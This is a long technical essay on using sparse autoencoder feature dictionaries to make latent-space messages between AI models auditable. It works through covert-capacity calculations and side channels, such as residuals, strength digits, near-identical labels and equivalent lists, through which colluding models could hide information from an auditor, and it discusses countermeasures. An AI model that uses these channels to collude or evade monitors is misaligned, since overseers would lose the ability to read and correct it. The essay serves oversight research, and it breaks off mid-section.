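# Sparse feature dictionaries as an auditable message format between AI systems

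## The proposal and its background

A sparse feature dictionary is a large table of patterns that a small neural network has learned to pick out in the internal state of an AI model. Each pattern, or feature, has an index number and usually a short description in ordinary language. Researchers developed these dictionaries to study single models, but they might also make messages between models readable. If two models exchange internal states instead of text, the sender could pass each state as a short list of dictionary entries, which an auditor could then look up.

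Most systems that combine several language models do not need this yet, because they communicate in text. A planner proposes a strategy in words, a critic replies in words and a coder edits the plan. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this exchange leaves a trace that also serves as an audit log. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) states that every deployed system of this kind still communicates in text. In research systems, though, models have begun to pass their internal states directly to each other. This practice, called latent communication, leaves no trace that can serve as an audit log.

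### Why models might stop using text

At each of its layers, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. To send another model a text message, it turns its activations into tokens one at a time, running the network once for each token. The receiver then processes all those tokens to rebuild an internal state that the sender already had. The computation required grows with the length of the messages and the number of rounds of communication.

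Text also drops information. A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it emits one, but the message keeps only the token it picked. Liu estimates that a single activation has 1,000 to 10,000 times the raw storage of a token, although storage is not the same as useful content. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) cites earlier findings that, by about halfway through its layers, a model has attached extra facts to the people and places in its input. The last layers discard much of this and keep what helps to predict the next word.

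Ramesh and Li tested whether a second model could use the discarded material. They gave one model a sentence placing a person at a landmark, and asked another model, which had not seen the sentence, what country the person was in. They paused the second model partway through its computation, replaced its activation for the last token with the first model's, and let it continue. With two copies of the same model, this closed nearly the whole gap between no communication and a single model given both prompts. Across all their tests, they report gains of up to 27% over text messages with less than a quarter of the compute.

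Later papers report similar kinds of savings. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, which raised accuracy by up to 14.6%, cut output tokens by 71–84% and ran end to end about four times faster than its text-based counterpart. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports an 8.5-fold speed-up over text in early experiments.

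The speed gains look more solid than the claim that models communicate better this way. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which a latent channel matched text but never beat it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced each latent message with one the sender had produced from a different test question. Latent messages had raised a small model's accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained after the swap. More than half the gain therefore did not depend on the message's information about the problem at hand. Moving a large internal state also takes time. Liu notes that a latent message saves time only when the computation it avoids takes longer than sending, aligning and inserting it, which may not be the case on short prompts or slow networks.

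### What the models pass

Three kinds of internal state have served as carriers. Embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, are easy to share but hold the least information because the model has not yet processed them. Hidden states are activations taken at the output of a layer, so they contain some of the model's processing of its context. The key-value cache stores two vectors per token at every layer, a key and a value, so that later tokens can draw on earlier ones without recomputation. LatentMAS places the sender's entire cache in front of the receiver's own. A cache holds the most detail, but it is also the largest carrier and the most tied to a particular architecture. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation.

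Feature dictionaries fit hidden states best, partly because researchers have mostly trained them on activations and partly because receivers seem to tolerate small errors in activations. That tolerance matters because a message rebuilt from a dictionary is always an approximation. Deng and colleagues hid the answer to a question from a receiver and gave it the internal state of a copy that had read the full passage. When they replaced the receiver's cached keys with fairly similar ones, its answers got much worse, but writing the copy's activations into the receiver worked without any training. However, they told the system which token positions to overwrite and chose the layer by trying several, and every transfer they attempted between different model families failed.

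### The loss of readability and some other remedies

People outside the exchange cannot read any of these carriers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists legibility to bystanders as one benefit of a shared language that latent channels give up. The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* raises a safety concern about this loss. When models hand over to each other in text, a plan to act against people's interests can only pass between them in words or in a code hidden within the words. With LatentMAS, the plan could pass without being put into words, and perhaps grow worse over many handovers. The post offers no evidence that this happens, and its author says that nobody has studied the long-run stability of such states. A similar argument about a single model's reasoning broke out in September 2026, when a news report claimed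 that the architecture of OpenAI's Astra could make its reasoning harder to monitor, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.

One remedy is to send text and latent state together. Liu recommends this where auditors need access, provided the system binds the two so that neither can change without the other. But the text may not carry what the models communicate. In *HyLaT* (2026), a hybrid protocol of this kind, each model's second round of latent output drew mostly on the other model's latent tokens from the previous round, which suggests that content was moving through the unreadable latent state.

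Another approach is to leave the message unchanged and train a reader for it. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a small network that answers a fixed set of questions about a cache, and compared its answers with the sender's public statement. In a synthetic test, this method caught 93% of substituted messages, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. But the reader works from a compressed copy of the cache, and Wang and colleagues prove that some changes to the message do not alter this copy but still reach the receiver.

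A feature dictionary would close that gap differently, by giving the receiver the compressed version too, so that the auditor and the receiver start from the same list.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In language models, it seems rare for a single number in an activation to stand for just one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

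The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, with some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

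If an activation is a blend of a few directions from a large set, a program might recover which ones and in what amounts. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the weight on a feature is its strength. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the SAE consists of two equations:

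z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and b is a fixed offset that the SAE learns. The encoder E is a matrix with one row per feature, and multiplying by it gives each feature a score. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, a very long vector with only k non-zero entries. The decoder D has one column per feature, which holds that feature's direction. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength in z and adds the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. The difference x − x̂ is the remainder, and its size is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the average squared length of the remainder.

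Earlier SAEs, including the one Bricken and colleagues used, had no fixed k. They kept lists short by penalising the total strength, which also pushed every strength towards zero. The top-k rule avoids this and gives every list the same length, which is an advantage in a message format. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a newer variant, BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of activations, so some activations get longer lists than others. The length of a list could then also convey information to the receiver.

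Dictionaries can be too large for people to label by hand. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Usually a language model writes each label instead, based on passages on which the feature was strongly active.

A small reconstruction error does not show that the labels mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every point in the activation space, and so reproduce every activation perfectly using one feature for each. Such a dictionary would be useless to an auditor. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

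### The protocol

With a dictionary in place, a message from one model to another goes through these steps:

1. The sender processes its input up to an agreed layer, and the system copies the activation at one or more token positions.
2. The encoder scores the features and keeps the k strongest. The message is now a list of pairs, each an index and a strength.
3. The system writes the list to a log and passes the same list to the receiver's side.
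4. An auditor, human or automated, looks up the label for each index. The labels play no part in the computation.
5. The decoder turns the list back into a vector, and the system inserts that vector into the receiver at an agreed layer, usually in place of the receiver's own activation. The receiver then continues as normal.

The closest existing match to the proposal is the set-up in Wu and Zhu (2026), *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. They took a channel through which two different vision-language models already exchanged internal states, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on its traffic, and fed the receiver the decoded vectors, with little change in average accuracy. Each feature in a message is stored as a two-byte index and a two-byte strength. Wu and Zhu were interested in compression rather than oversight, but their set-up gives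 an idea of how much an auditor would have to read. A message covers 1,026 positions, so even at four features per position it adds 4,104 entries to the log. Only 18 of the positions are supposed to carry content, and logging only those would reduce the list to 72 entries.

Wu and Zhu fitted their dictionary to a frozen channel between two models, and training the SAE changed neither model. A dictionary fitted this way describes structure that was already there. The sender has been under no pressure to work around the dictionary, which is reassuring for an auditor, but it has also been under no pressure to fit its message into k features, and whatever does not fit ends up in the remainder.

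The alternative is to train the dictionary as the channel. The list is a bottleneck from the start, and the receiver's task errors propagate back through the decoder to adjust the encoder, and perhaps both models as well. The models can then learn to put the information the task requires into the list, but they may also learn to use features in ways that the labels do not describe. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar kind of training, although its messages are dense vectors instead of feature lists. A sender was trained to compress its messages for a frozen receiver, and was rewarded for the receiver's success and for staying close to the effect of the uncompressed messages. The objective did not reward readability. Training a sparse bottleneck in the same way would not reward accurate labels either, unless its designers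 added a reward for them.

### A toy message

A small example shows what ends up in the log and what does not. Suppose activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has four features:

| Index | Direction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | Paris |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | hotel |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | urgent |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | hotel in Paris |

Suppose the sender's activation is (3, 4, 0.2), the offset is zero, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying its direction by the activation, number by number, and adding the results. The scores are 3, 4, 0.2 and 5. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the fourth feature, so the log has a single entry: feature 4, strength 5, "hotel in Paris". The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.2).

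The reconstruction is very good, with a remainder of about 0.16% of the activation's squared length. But that remainder is the entire "urgent" component, and a receiver might well act on such a faint signal. The log would look the same whether the system inserts the decoded vector or the original activation. If it inserts the decoded vector, the signal is gone and the log is complete. If it inserts the original activation, perhaps because performance is better that way, the signal reaches the receiver but not the auditor.

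The example also shows that more than one list can describe the same vector. Feature 1 at strength 3 together with feature 2 at strength 4 decodes to the same (3, 4, 0). The receiver gets only the vector, so it cannot tell the two lists apart, but an auditor would read "Paris, hotel" in one case and "hotel in Paris" in the other. The difference is harmless here but might not be with other labels.

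Overlapping directions also cause errors in the encoder. With k = 2, the simple scoring rule would add feature 2 at strength 4 to the list, and the decoder would produce (3, 8, 0), counting the hotel twice. Adding feature 3 at strength 0.2 instead would make the reconstruction exact. Training is meant to teach the encoder to allow for such overlaps. The toy dictionary is unusually crowded. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures crowding on a scale from 0 to 1, as the average of each feature's largest overlap with any other feature. The toy dictionary scores 0.55. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score far lower, although learned features may not be as spread out as random directions.

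### Three demands on the record

The log counts as a record of what the models communicated only if the receiver gets nothing beyond what is on the list and each label describes what the receiver takes from its feature. Both conditions must keep holding as the models change.

To ensure that the receiver gets only what is on the list, the system has to discard the remainder and prevent the two models from sharing a cache, document or other route around the log. Zhang and Emu's audit depends on the same kind of isolation, since they can attribute an effect to the message only if nothing else that passes between the models changes. Even with this isolation, a sender could in principle hide information in the extra digits of the feature strengths. An auditor who reads "hotel in Paris" will hardly care whether the strength was 5 or 5.01, but the receiver gets a slightly different vector in each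 case.

Labels raise a harder problem, because they usually describe when a feature becomes active in the sender, while the auditor wants to know what it does in the receiver. Bricken and colleagues (2023) wrote that a good decomposition should have features whose triggers people can interpret and whose downstream effects are consistent with that interpretation. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described features separately by what activates them and by what happens when an experimenter changes their strength. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions were not equivalent for 70.7%. Both can still be correct, since a feature that responds to questions might promote answers. But a label based only on what activates a feature in the sender is a weak guide to what the feature does in the receiver, and the mismatch could be greater when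 the receiver is a different model.

The 2023 criteria apply to one fixed model and do not address change over time, although developers update models constantly. Liu warns that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can shift a model's internal geometry without changing the shape of its vectors, so an old dictionary would still produce tidy lists from a model it no longer fits. Liu also wants papers on latent communication to report the exact model versions and the layer the state came from. An audit log would need the same details, plus the version of the dictionary. An auditor could then tell which labels were in use when the models exchanged a message, but not whether those labels were still accurate.

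## Theory: how much a feature message can carry unseen

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through notes carried by the warden's staff, and the warden allows this only if he can read every note. To plan an escape, the prisoners have to hide a second message inside one that the warden will pass on. With feature messages, the two models are the prisoners and the auditor who reads the labels is the warden.

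The problem grew out of schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban. The host of the communication channel had to be able to read each message, and the receiver had to be sure that nobody had forged it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives a simple way to cheat. Suppose that every message has two encrypted versions that look the same to the host and decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever version arrives and finds the message he expected. The receiver decrypts it too, but also checks which version it was, and so learns one extra bit that is not in the text.

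More versions would carry more bits. If a message has m bits of content and r bits to prove it is authentic, a sender can send up to r hidden bits, but this weakens protection against forgery. Simmons found that two digital signature schemes of the time could carry a hidden message as long as the open one.

By the same reasoning, the covert capacity of a feature message format is the amount of information a receiver could learn from a message beyond what an auditor can read in it. If N different messages look the same to the auditor but different to the receiver, the capacity is log₂ N bits. In the example with two encrypted versions, N is 2 and the capacity is one bit.

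Simmons's prisoners could agree on a code before they went to their cells. Two models would have to acquire one some other way, perhaps through joint training, or because they are copies of one model and respond to the same patterns. Covert capacity is the most they could hide with a perfect code, but it does not show that they have one.

### Counting the bits

If a dictionary has 32,768 features and 16 are active at each token position, identifying the active ones takes about 196 bits, the base-2 logarithm of C(32768, 16). Their strengths, at 16 bits each, take another 256 bits. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the system also sends the remainder in full, that adds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. A small remainder takes as many bits as a large one, because each number takes 16 bits whatever its size.

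| Part of the message, per token position | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are active | log₂ C(32768, 16) | 196 |
| Their strengths | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| The whole list | 196 + 256 | 452 |
| The remainder, sent in full | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| For comparison, one token of text | log₂ 150,000 | 17 |

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, had already described the SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend who has the decoder, though they did so to choose better dictionaries. They calculate that a message needs at most L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits used for each feature's strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. For an SAE on GPT-2, this bound was 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the activation itself at similar precision, though the SAE captured only 93%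 of the variance.

For the list above, the same formula gives 496 bits, 44 more than the table gives. The difference comes from the order of the entries. Sixteen entries can appear in 16! orders, and log₂ 16! is about 44, so a format that does not fix the order can carry about 44 extra bits. Storage formats can also leave room for extra information. Wu and Zhu need only 12 bits to number their 4,096 features but store each index in 16, which adds 16,416 bits of padding over the 4,104 entries of a full message. The decoder ignores both the order and the padding, so this information could only reach a program that reads the raw list. Sorting the entries and requiring the padding to be zero removes both channels without reducing fidelity.

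The limit for text is much lower. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateBridge* that a message of K tokens from a vocabulary of V is one of Vᴷ possible sequences, so the receiver cannot learn more than K log₂ V bits from it. With a vocabulary of about 150,000, a message of 64 tokens carries at most 1,101 bits, or about 17 per token. This limit includes both open and hidden content, so even a perfect code could not hide more than about 17 bits in a token. The feature list for a single position can carry as much as 26 tokens of text.

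A message may need fewer positions than it would need tokens. At four features per position, the 18 positions meant to carry content in Wu and Zhu's set-up have room for about 1,930 bits, the same as 112 tokens of text. That is still a short message for systems in which models write each other plans and critiques. The total capacity of feature lists is therefore not alarming in itself, but it matters how much of that capacity the labels fail to show.

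### Why the ceiling may be far above actual use

Liu's figure of over 40,000 bits for a single activation counts only raw storage. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) estimates the capacity of m continuous vectors more carefully, as m × d_eff × log₂ B bits, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that can vary effectively and B is the number of distinguishable values each can take. If all 4,096 coordinates vary freely over 65,536 values, one vector carries 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. If only 500 coordinates are effective and each has four distinguishable values, it carries 1,000 bits. These figures are upper bounds because the usable amount also depends on how well the sender encodes information and how well the receiver uses it. Peng and colleagues attach the same condition to their comparison with text.

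Some evidence suggests that ordinary messages use little of the available capacity. Of the 4,096 features in Wu and Zhu's main dictionary, only 50 were ever active. A choice of 16 features can carry 148 bits when drawn from all 4,096, but only 42 bits when drawn from those 50. More than 100 bits per position therefore went unused, and an auditor could treat any of the other 4,046 features as suspicious if it appeared. But Wu and Zhu say that so few features might have been active because SAE training failed, rather than because the channel has a small vocabulary. They also say that they did not directly estimate the information in the messages.

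None of these counts measures motive. A frozen sender has been under no pressure to develop a hidden code, but some networks trained under such pressure have learned to hide information in their outputs. An upper bound is useful in a safety case because it holds whatever the models have learned. If a format has room for only five hidden bits, we can rule out a hidden paragraph without studying the models' intentions.

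### Four side channels

The **remainder** is by far the largest side channel, if the system sends it. As in the toy message, a list that explains nearly all of an activation can still miss something important. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in one model's activations but missed 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction. The system could log the remainder, but unlike the other side channels, it would have no labels for an auditor to look up.

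A sender could hide information in the **low-order digits of the strengths**. Everything else it might exploit is already in the log, though the labels don't explain it. The strengths take up 256 of the list's 452 bits, and honest messages may need far fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and could round each strength to about 5 bits with almost no change in reconstruction error. If the same were true here, up to 11 bits of each strength would be spare, or 176 bits per position. Language models may need more precision than small images of digits, so this figure is a rough guide.

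In the toy message, strengths of 5 and 5.01 decode to (3, 4, 0) and (3.006, 4.008, 0), so a receiver that had learned to tell them apart would gain one bit of information.

Strength can also change a feature's meaning without any attempt to hide information. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that was active inside the documentation strings of Python code over the top 70% of its range, but in a wide variety of text unrelated to code at lower strengths. A label based on the strongest examples would mislead an auditor whenever the feature appeared weakly in a message. The paper also mentions a general concern that uninterpretable information could be hidden in the exact strengths of SAE features, and this feature suggests one way that could happen in an ordinary dictionary.

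**Features with near-identical labels.** A dictionary may contain many features whose labels an auditor would read as the same. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, which arise from how large dictionaries divide concepts. Suppose each of the 16 active features is one of eight with labels like this. Choosing one of eight carries 3 bits, so the list can carry 48 hidden bits per position. This is Simmons's trick with eight versions of each entry instead of two.

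The receiver can only use those bits if it can tell the alternatives' directions apart. Two labels may read alike because the features are almost the same, in which case the choice between them has little effect, or because the labeller described two quite different features in the same vague terms. Vague labels therefore create covert capacity even when the dictionary is good. The sender can only control the list by shaping its activation so that the encoder picks the features it wants. This makes the channel harder to use but doesn't reduce the maximum it can carry, provided that every list has some activation that produces it.

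**Different lists for the same vector.** The sender can write the toy message as "Paris, hotel", as "hotel in Paris", or as a mix of all three features. For example, "hotel in Paris" at strength 1, "Paris" at 2.4 and "hotel" at 3.2 also decode to (3, 4, 0). In general, the list decodes to this vector for any strength t from 0 to 5 on "hotel in Paris", with 3 − 0.6t on "Paris" and 4 − 0.8t on "hotel". If the format stores t at 16 bits, the choice of t could carry up to 16 bits to anyone who reads the list.

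The decoded vector is the same each time, so this choice has zero covert capacity by the definition above. The danger is that a sender could choose the most innocent-sounding description of that vector. If another component reads the list too, such as an automated monitor that is a copy of the sender, the choice is also an ordinary side channel.

Real dictionaries have this freedom too. In many language models, a few very large values, called massive activations, put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan show that the top-k rule allows infinitely many ways to build such a component exactly from a few features. One feature can point along that direction, or several can point partly along it, with their other components canceling out. SAEs that differed only in their random starting point reached different solutions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features most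 important to the model had no match in a second SAE training run.

These are differences between dictionaries, and a fixed encoder still gives one list for each activation, but they affect how the labels should be read. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of an important feature outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, which fits the idea that the feature was there partly to cancel others. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that features are interpretable only if people can understand each one separately and then add up the explanations. An auditor who reads two cancelling features as two things the sender mentioned has misread the message, even if both labels are accurate.

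### Dropping the remainder

The simplest remedy is to send only the list. This removes up to 65,536 bits per position and leaves the 452 in the list. The effect on accuracy depends on what the dictionary misses. When Wu and Zhu did this with four features per position, mean accuracy over seven tasks went from 49.85% to 49.77%, but accuracy on one of the two coding tasks fell from 39.6% to 36.0%. They ran each test only once and give no measure of uncertainty, so neither change is firm evidence.

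Developers can reduce what the dictionary misses, but that lengthens the message. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ways of coding a vision model's activations by how many bits each needs at a chosen level of error. Its method activates blocks of several directions at a time, and larger blocks leave a smaller remainder but need more numbers to describe. The same trade-off holds for plain lists. In the running example, going from 16 to 32 active features lengthens the list from 452 to 874 bits, and gives the sender twice as many strengths to hide information in and the auditor twice as many labels to read.

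### Rounding the strengths

If the system rounds each strength to 4 bits, the 16 strengths carry 64 bits in total instead of 256. If it records only whether each feature is on or off, the strengths carry none. In the toy message, rounding to whole numbers would turn 5.01 back into 5.

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction loss at different levels of feature precision on one layer of a small Llama model. The loss was 0.0110 with one bit per feature, 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. Most of the improvement came from the second bit, which suggests that a message format could use very coarse feature strengths. But they trained the autoencoder for each precision rather than rounding the strengths afterwards, and they did not limit the number of active features as a top-k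 message would. When they used the one-bit version to compress stored activations to 1–2% of their size, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt vectors and the originals was between 0.68 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction.

Binary strengths may also move the problem to other features. Quirke and colleagues trained binary versions of SAEs and of transcoders, which predict a component's output instead of rebuilding its input. The average feature became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse, and inserting the result into the language model hurt its predictions more. Some binary features were also active extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these had no clear meaning. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the binary versions lost their advantage on the smaller model they studied. They suspect that information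 once carried by low strengths had moved into these very common features.

For an auditor this would be a poor trade, since it would replace a side channel in the digits with entries that nobody can label. The result may not generalize, because in a single run on a larger model, binary transcoders stayed ahead even after the weighting. Still, Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary features for most purposes, and two or three bits per strength looks like a better compromise than one.

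Tests of rounding should also measure more than average performance. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits throughout four language models. With the best settings, perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6–16%. Accuracy on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory fell by 10–23%. A model lost facts that none of the other models knew six to eight times as often as facts they all knew. A message would be rounded only once, so it should lose less, but it might lose the same kind of content. Coarse rounding turns small values into zeros, which deletes a weak signal whether it is a hidden code or an honest mention of something obscure.

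### Re-encoding the message

Rounding does not prevent a sender from hiding information in its choice between similar labels or equivalent lists. To address this, a trusted party could rewrite each message. American postal censors did this with telegrams during the Second World War, in case the exact wording was a signal. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that the original wording was a signal.

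With feature lists, the trusted party would decode the list into a vector, encode the vector again and pass on only the new list. "Paris, hotel" and "hotel in Paris" both decode to (3, 4, 0), and with k = 1 the toy encoder turns both into "hotel in Paris" at strength 5, so the recipient can't tell which version the sender chose. Re-encoding also removes any information in the order or padding.

This works best if the encoder has a clear rule for choosing among equivalent lists. One candidate is a small penalty on total strength. In the toy example, the separate features have a total strength of 7, the combined feature has 5, and every mixture falls in between, so the penalty picks the combined feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to top-k training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred between training runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity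 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

They also tried removing the dominant direction before encoding and adding it back afterwards, which had a similar effect and reduced the error on the rest of the activation. A message, though, would have to include the part they added back as an extra number alongside the list. That might be acceptable if the system rounds this number too.

The choice between features with near-identical labels survives re-encoding, because their directions differ and decoding preserves the difference. To remove that choice, the trusted party would have to merge the features, for example by sorting the 32,768 features into 4,096 groups of eight and sending only each feature's group. Choosing 16 groups takes about 148 bits, compared with 196 for choosing 16 features, so merging removes the 48 bits from the earlier example. The receiver then gets one typical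 direction for each group. If the differences between the features for "P" in different contexts mattered, the receiver loses that context.

Checking can also damage honest messages. Ideally, a list from the standard encoder would come back unchanged after the trusted party decoded and re-encoded it. *LILAC* (2026), which presents a speech compression system, calls this property codec idempotence and writes it as E(D(c)) = c. Ordinary SAE training doesn't guarantee it. With k = 2, the toy encoder counts the hotel twice on the first pass and produces (3, 8, 0). A second pass gives "hotel in Paris" at 8.2 and "hotel" at 8, which decodes to (4.92, 14.56, 0), and the message's magnitude keeps growing with each further check.

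A trained encoder should do much better, but similar drift affects audio compression. *Code Drift* (2024) tracks how sound quality and codes change when neural audio systems repeatedly process their own output, and reports that extra training for idempotence made quality more stable. LILAC guarantees idempotence by construction. The encoder applies a reversible transform, rounds some of the resulting numbers and discards the rest. The decoder fills in the missing numbers, and the encoder discards them again on the next pass. An SAE cannot copy this directly, since no reversible transform turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 independent ones. Training the SAE for idempotence, then checking how many honest lists survive unchanged, seems more realistic.

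Finally, a party that can rewrite messages can also forge them, which the test-ban schemes were meant to prevent. Rewriting would break any digital signature from the sender, but the trusted party could sign the new list itself. That would also stop the sender from hiding bits in a signature.

### Adding noise

A different approach is to bury hidden signals under random noise. For noise with a normal distribution, information theory gives the most that a signal spread over d dimensions can carry:

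capacity = (d/2) log₂(1 + SNR)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power (average squared size) of the hidden signal divided by that of the noise. With 4,096 dimensions, the capacity is 2,048 bits per position when the signal and noise have equal power. If the hidden signal has 1% of the noise's power, the capacity drops to about 29 bits per position.

Those 29 bits are fewer than two tokens of text could carry, but they are enough to pick one item out of 500 million. Over 18 positions the limit is about 530 bits, so noise slows hidden communication without stopping it. In practice, a receiver would need a very good code to get close to the limit at such low power. The noise must also be unpredictable, because if the models could work out the random numbers in advance, the receiver could subtract them.

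Noise limits hidden signals much more effectively once the remainder is removed. If noise is added only to the 16 strengths, a signal hidden in their digits has 16 dimensions. The same formula gives a capacity of 8 bits if the signal has as much power as the noise, and about 0.1 bits if it has 1% as much. The noise does not change which features are on the list, so the near-identical labels would still need merging.

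The drawback is that noise degrades honest signals as well as hidden ones. In the toy activation (3, 4, 0.2), suppose someone added enough noise that the "urgent" component had only 1% of the noise's power. The noise would need about 16% of the power of the whole message, and each of the three numbers would typically move by more than 1. That might turn a message about a hotel in Paris into one about a hotel somewhere else.

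It is hard to predict how rounding or noise would affect a real receiver. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced rounding error with random noise of the same size in one part of a model, the noise harmed the model's ability to use information in its context less than rounding had. But when they perturbed the inputs throughout one Llama model, noise of the same size as the rounding error reduced accuracy on factual questions 3.1 times as much as rounding did, even though perplexity was the same. A system designer would therefore have to test noise and rounding separately on the tasks the receiver performs.

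### What remains after the remedies

If a system drops the remainder, makes the strengths binary, re-encodes every list and merges features with near-identical labels, 148 bits remain, and they encode which of the 4,096 labeled groups are active. If the labels describe the information the receiver gets from the features, the covert capacity as defined above is zero.

Even then, the sender could use an open message as a code, with "hotel" standing for something else. Simmons's host could defend against this because he knew in advance what each message ought to contain. An auditor of AI systems usually doesn't, since the models would have little reason to communicate if the contents were already known. Text has the same weakness, because an auditor can read every word of a plan and still not be certain that it contains no code. It therefore seems reasonable to require that feature messages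 hide no more than text could, rather than nothing at all. The bit counts suggest that a well-designed format might meet that standard, but only by giving up some of the detail that makes activations worth sending.

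## Measurements: what the reconstruction leaves out

In the running example, a remainder sent in full takes 65,536 bits per position, but most of those bits could be noise. To find out what remainders contain, researchers fit a dictionary to a trained language model's activations and study what the dictionary misses.

Their results are strong evidence that the remainder has structure, and fairly good evidence that it contains information a receiver could use, at least when the receiver is a copy of the sender. None of the experiments shows a model putting messages in it.

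### Two common scores

Papers on dictionaries usually report two scores. The fraction of variance explained measures how close the reconstructions are to the original activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The symbol x̄ stands for the average activation over the whole dataset. A dictionary that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect dictionary would score 1.

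Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text after the reconstruction replaces the activation. It uses the next-token loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) defines the score as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

where L_clean is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation.

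Both scores can be high even when a message has lost something important. Variance explained depends mostly on the largest components, so a dictionary can score highly while missing a faint signal like "urgent" in the toy message.

Loss recovered has a different problem. Its baseline is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros, which nearly destroys the model's performance, so even a poor reconstruction can score well. Suppose the loss is 3 normally, 12 with zeros and 3.5 with the reconstruction. The score is 8.5/9, or 94%, even though the model has gone from being about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens to choosing among 33. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reporting the increase in loss, which would be 0.5 here.

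Even the plain increase in loss is an average over ordinary text, while a message between agents may depend on one unusual detail. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on that detail, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. The model then gives the right token about 1/150 of its earlier probability, but the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats and loss recovered is still above 99.9%.

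In all these tests, the same model produced the activation and read the reconstruction. A different receiver might depend on other parts of the activation.

### Errors that do more harm than their size suggests

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are worse than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small first with their SAE reconstructions and then with random points equally far from the originals, and measured how much the model's predictions changed each time. He used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and so captures changes that the loss can miss.

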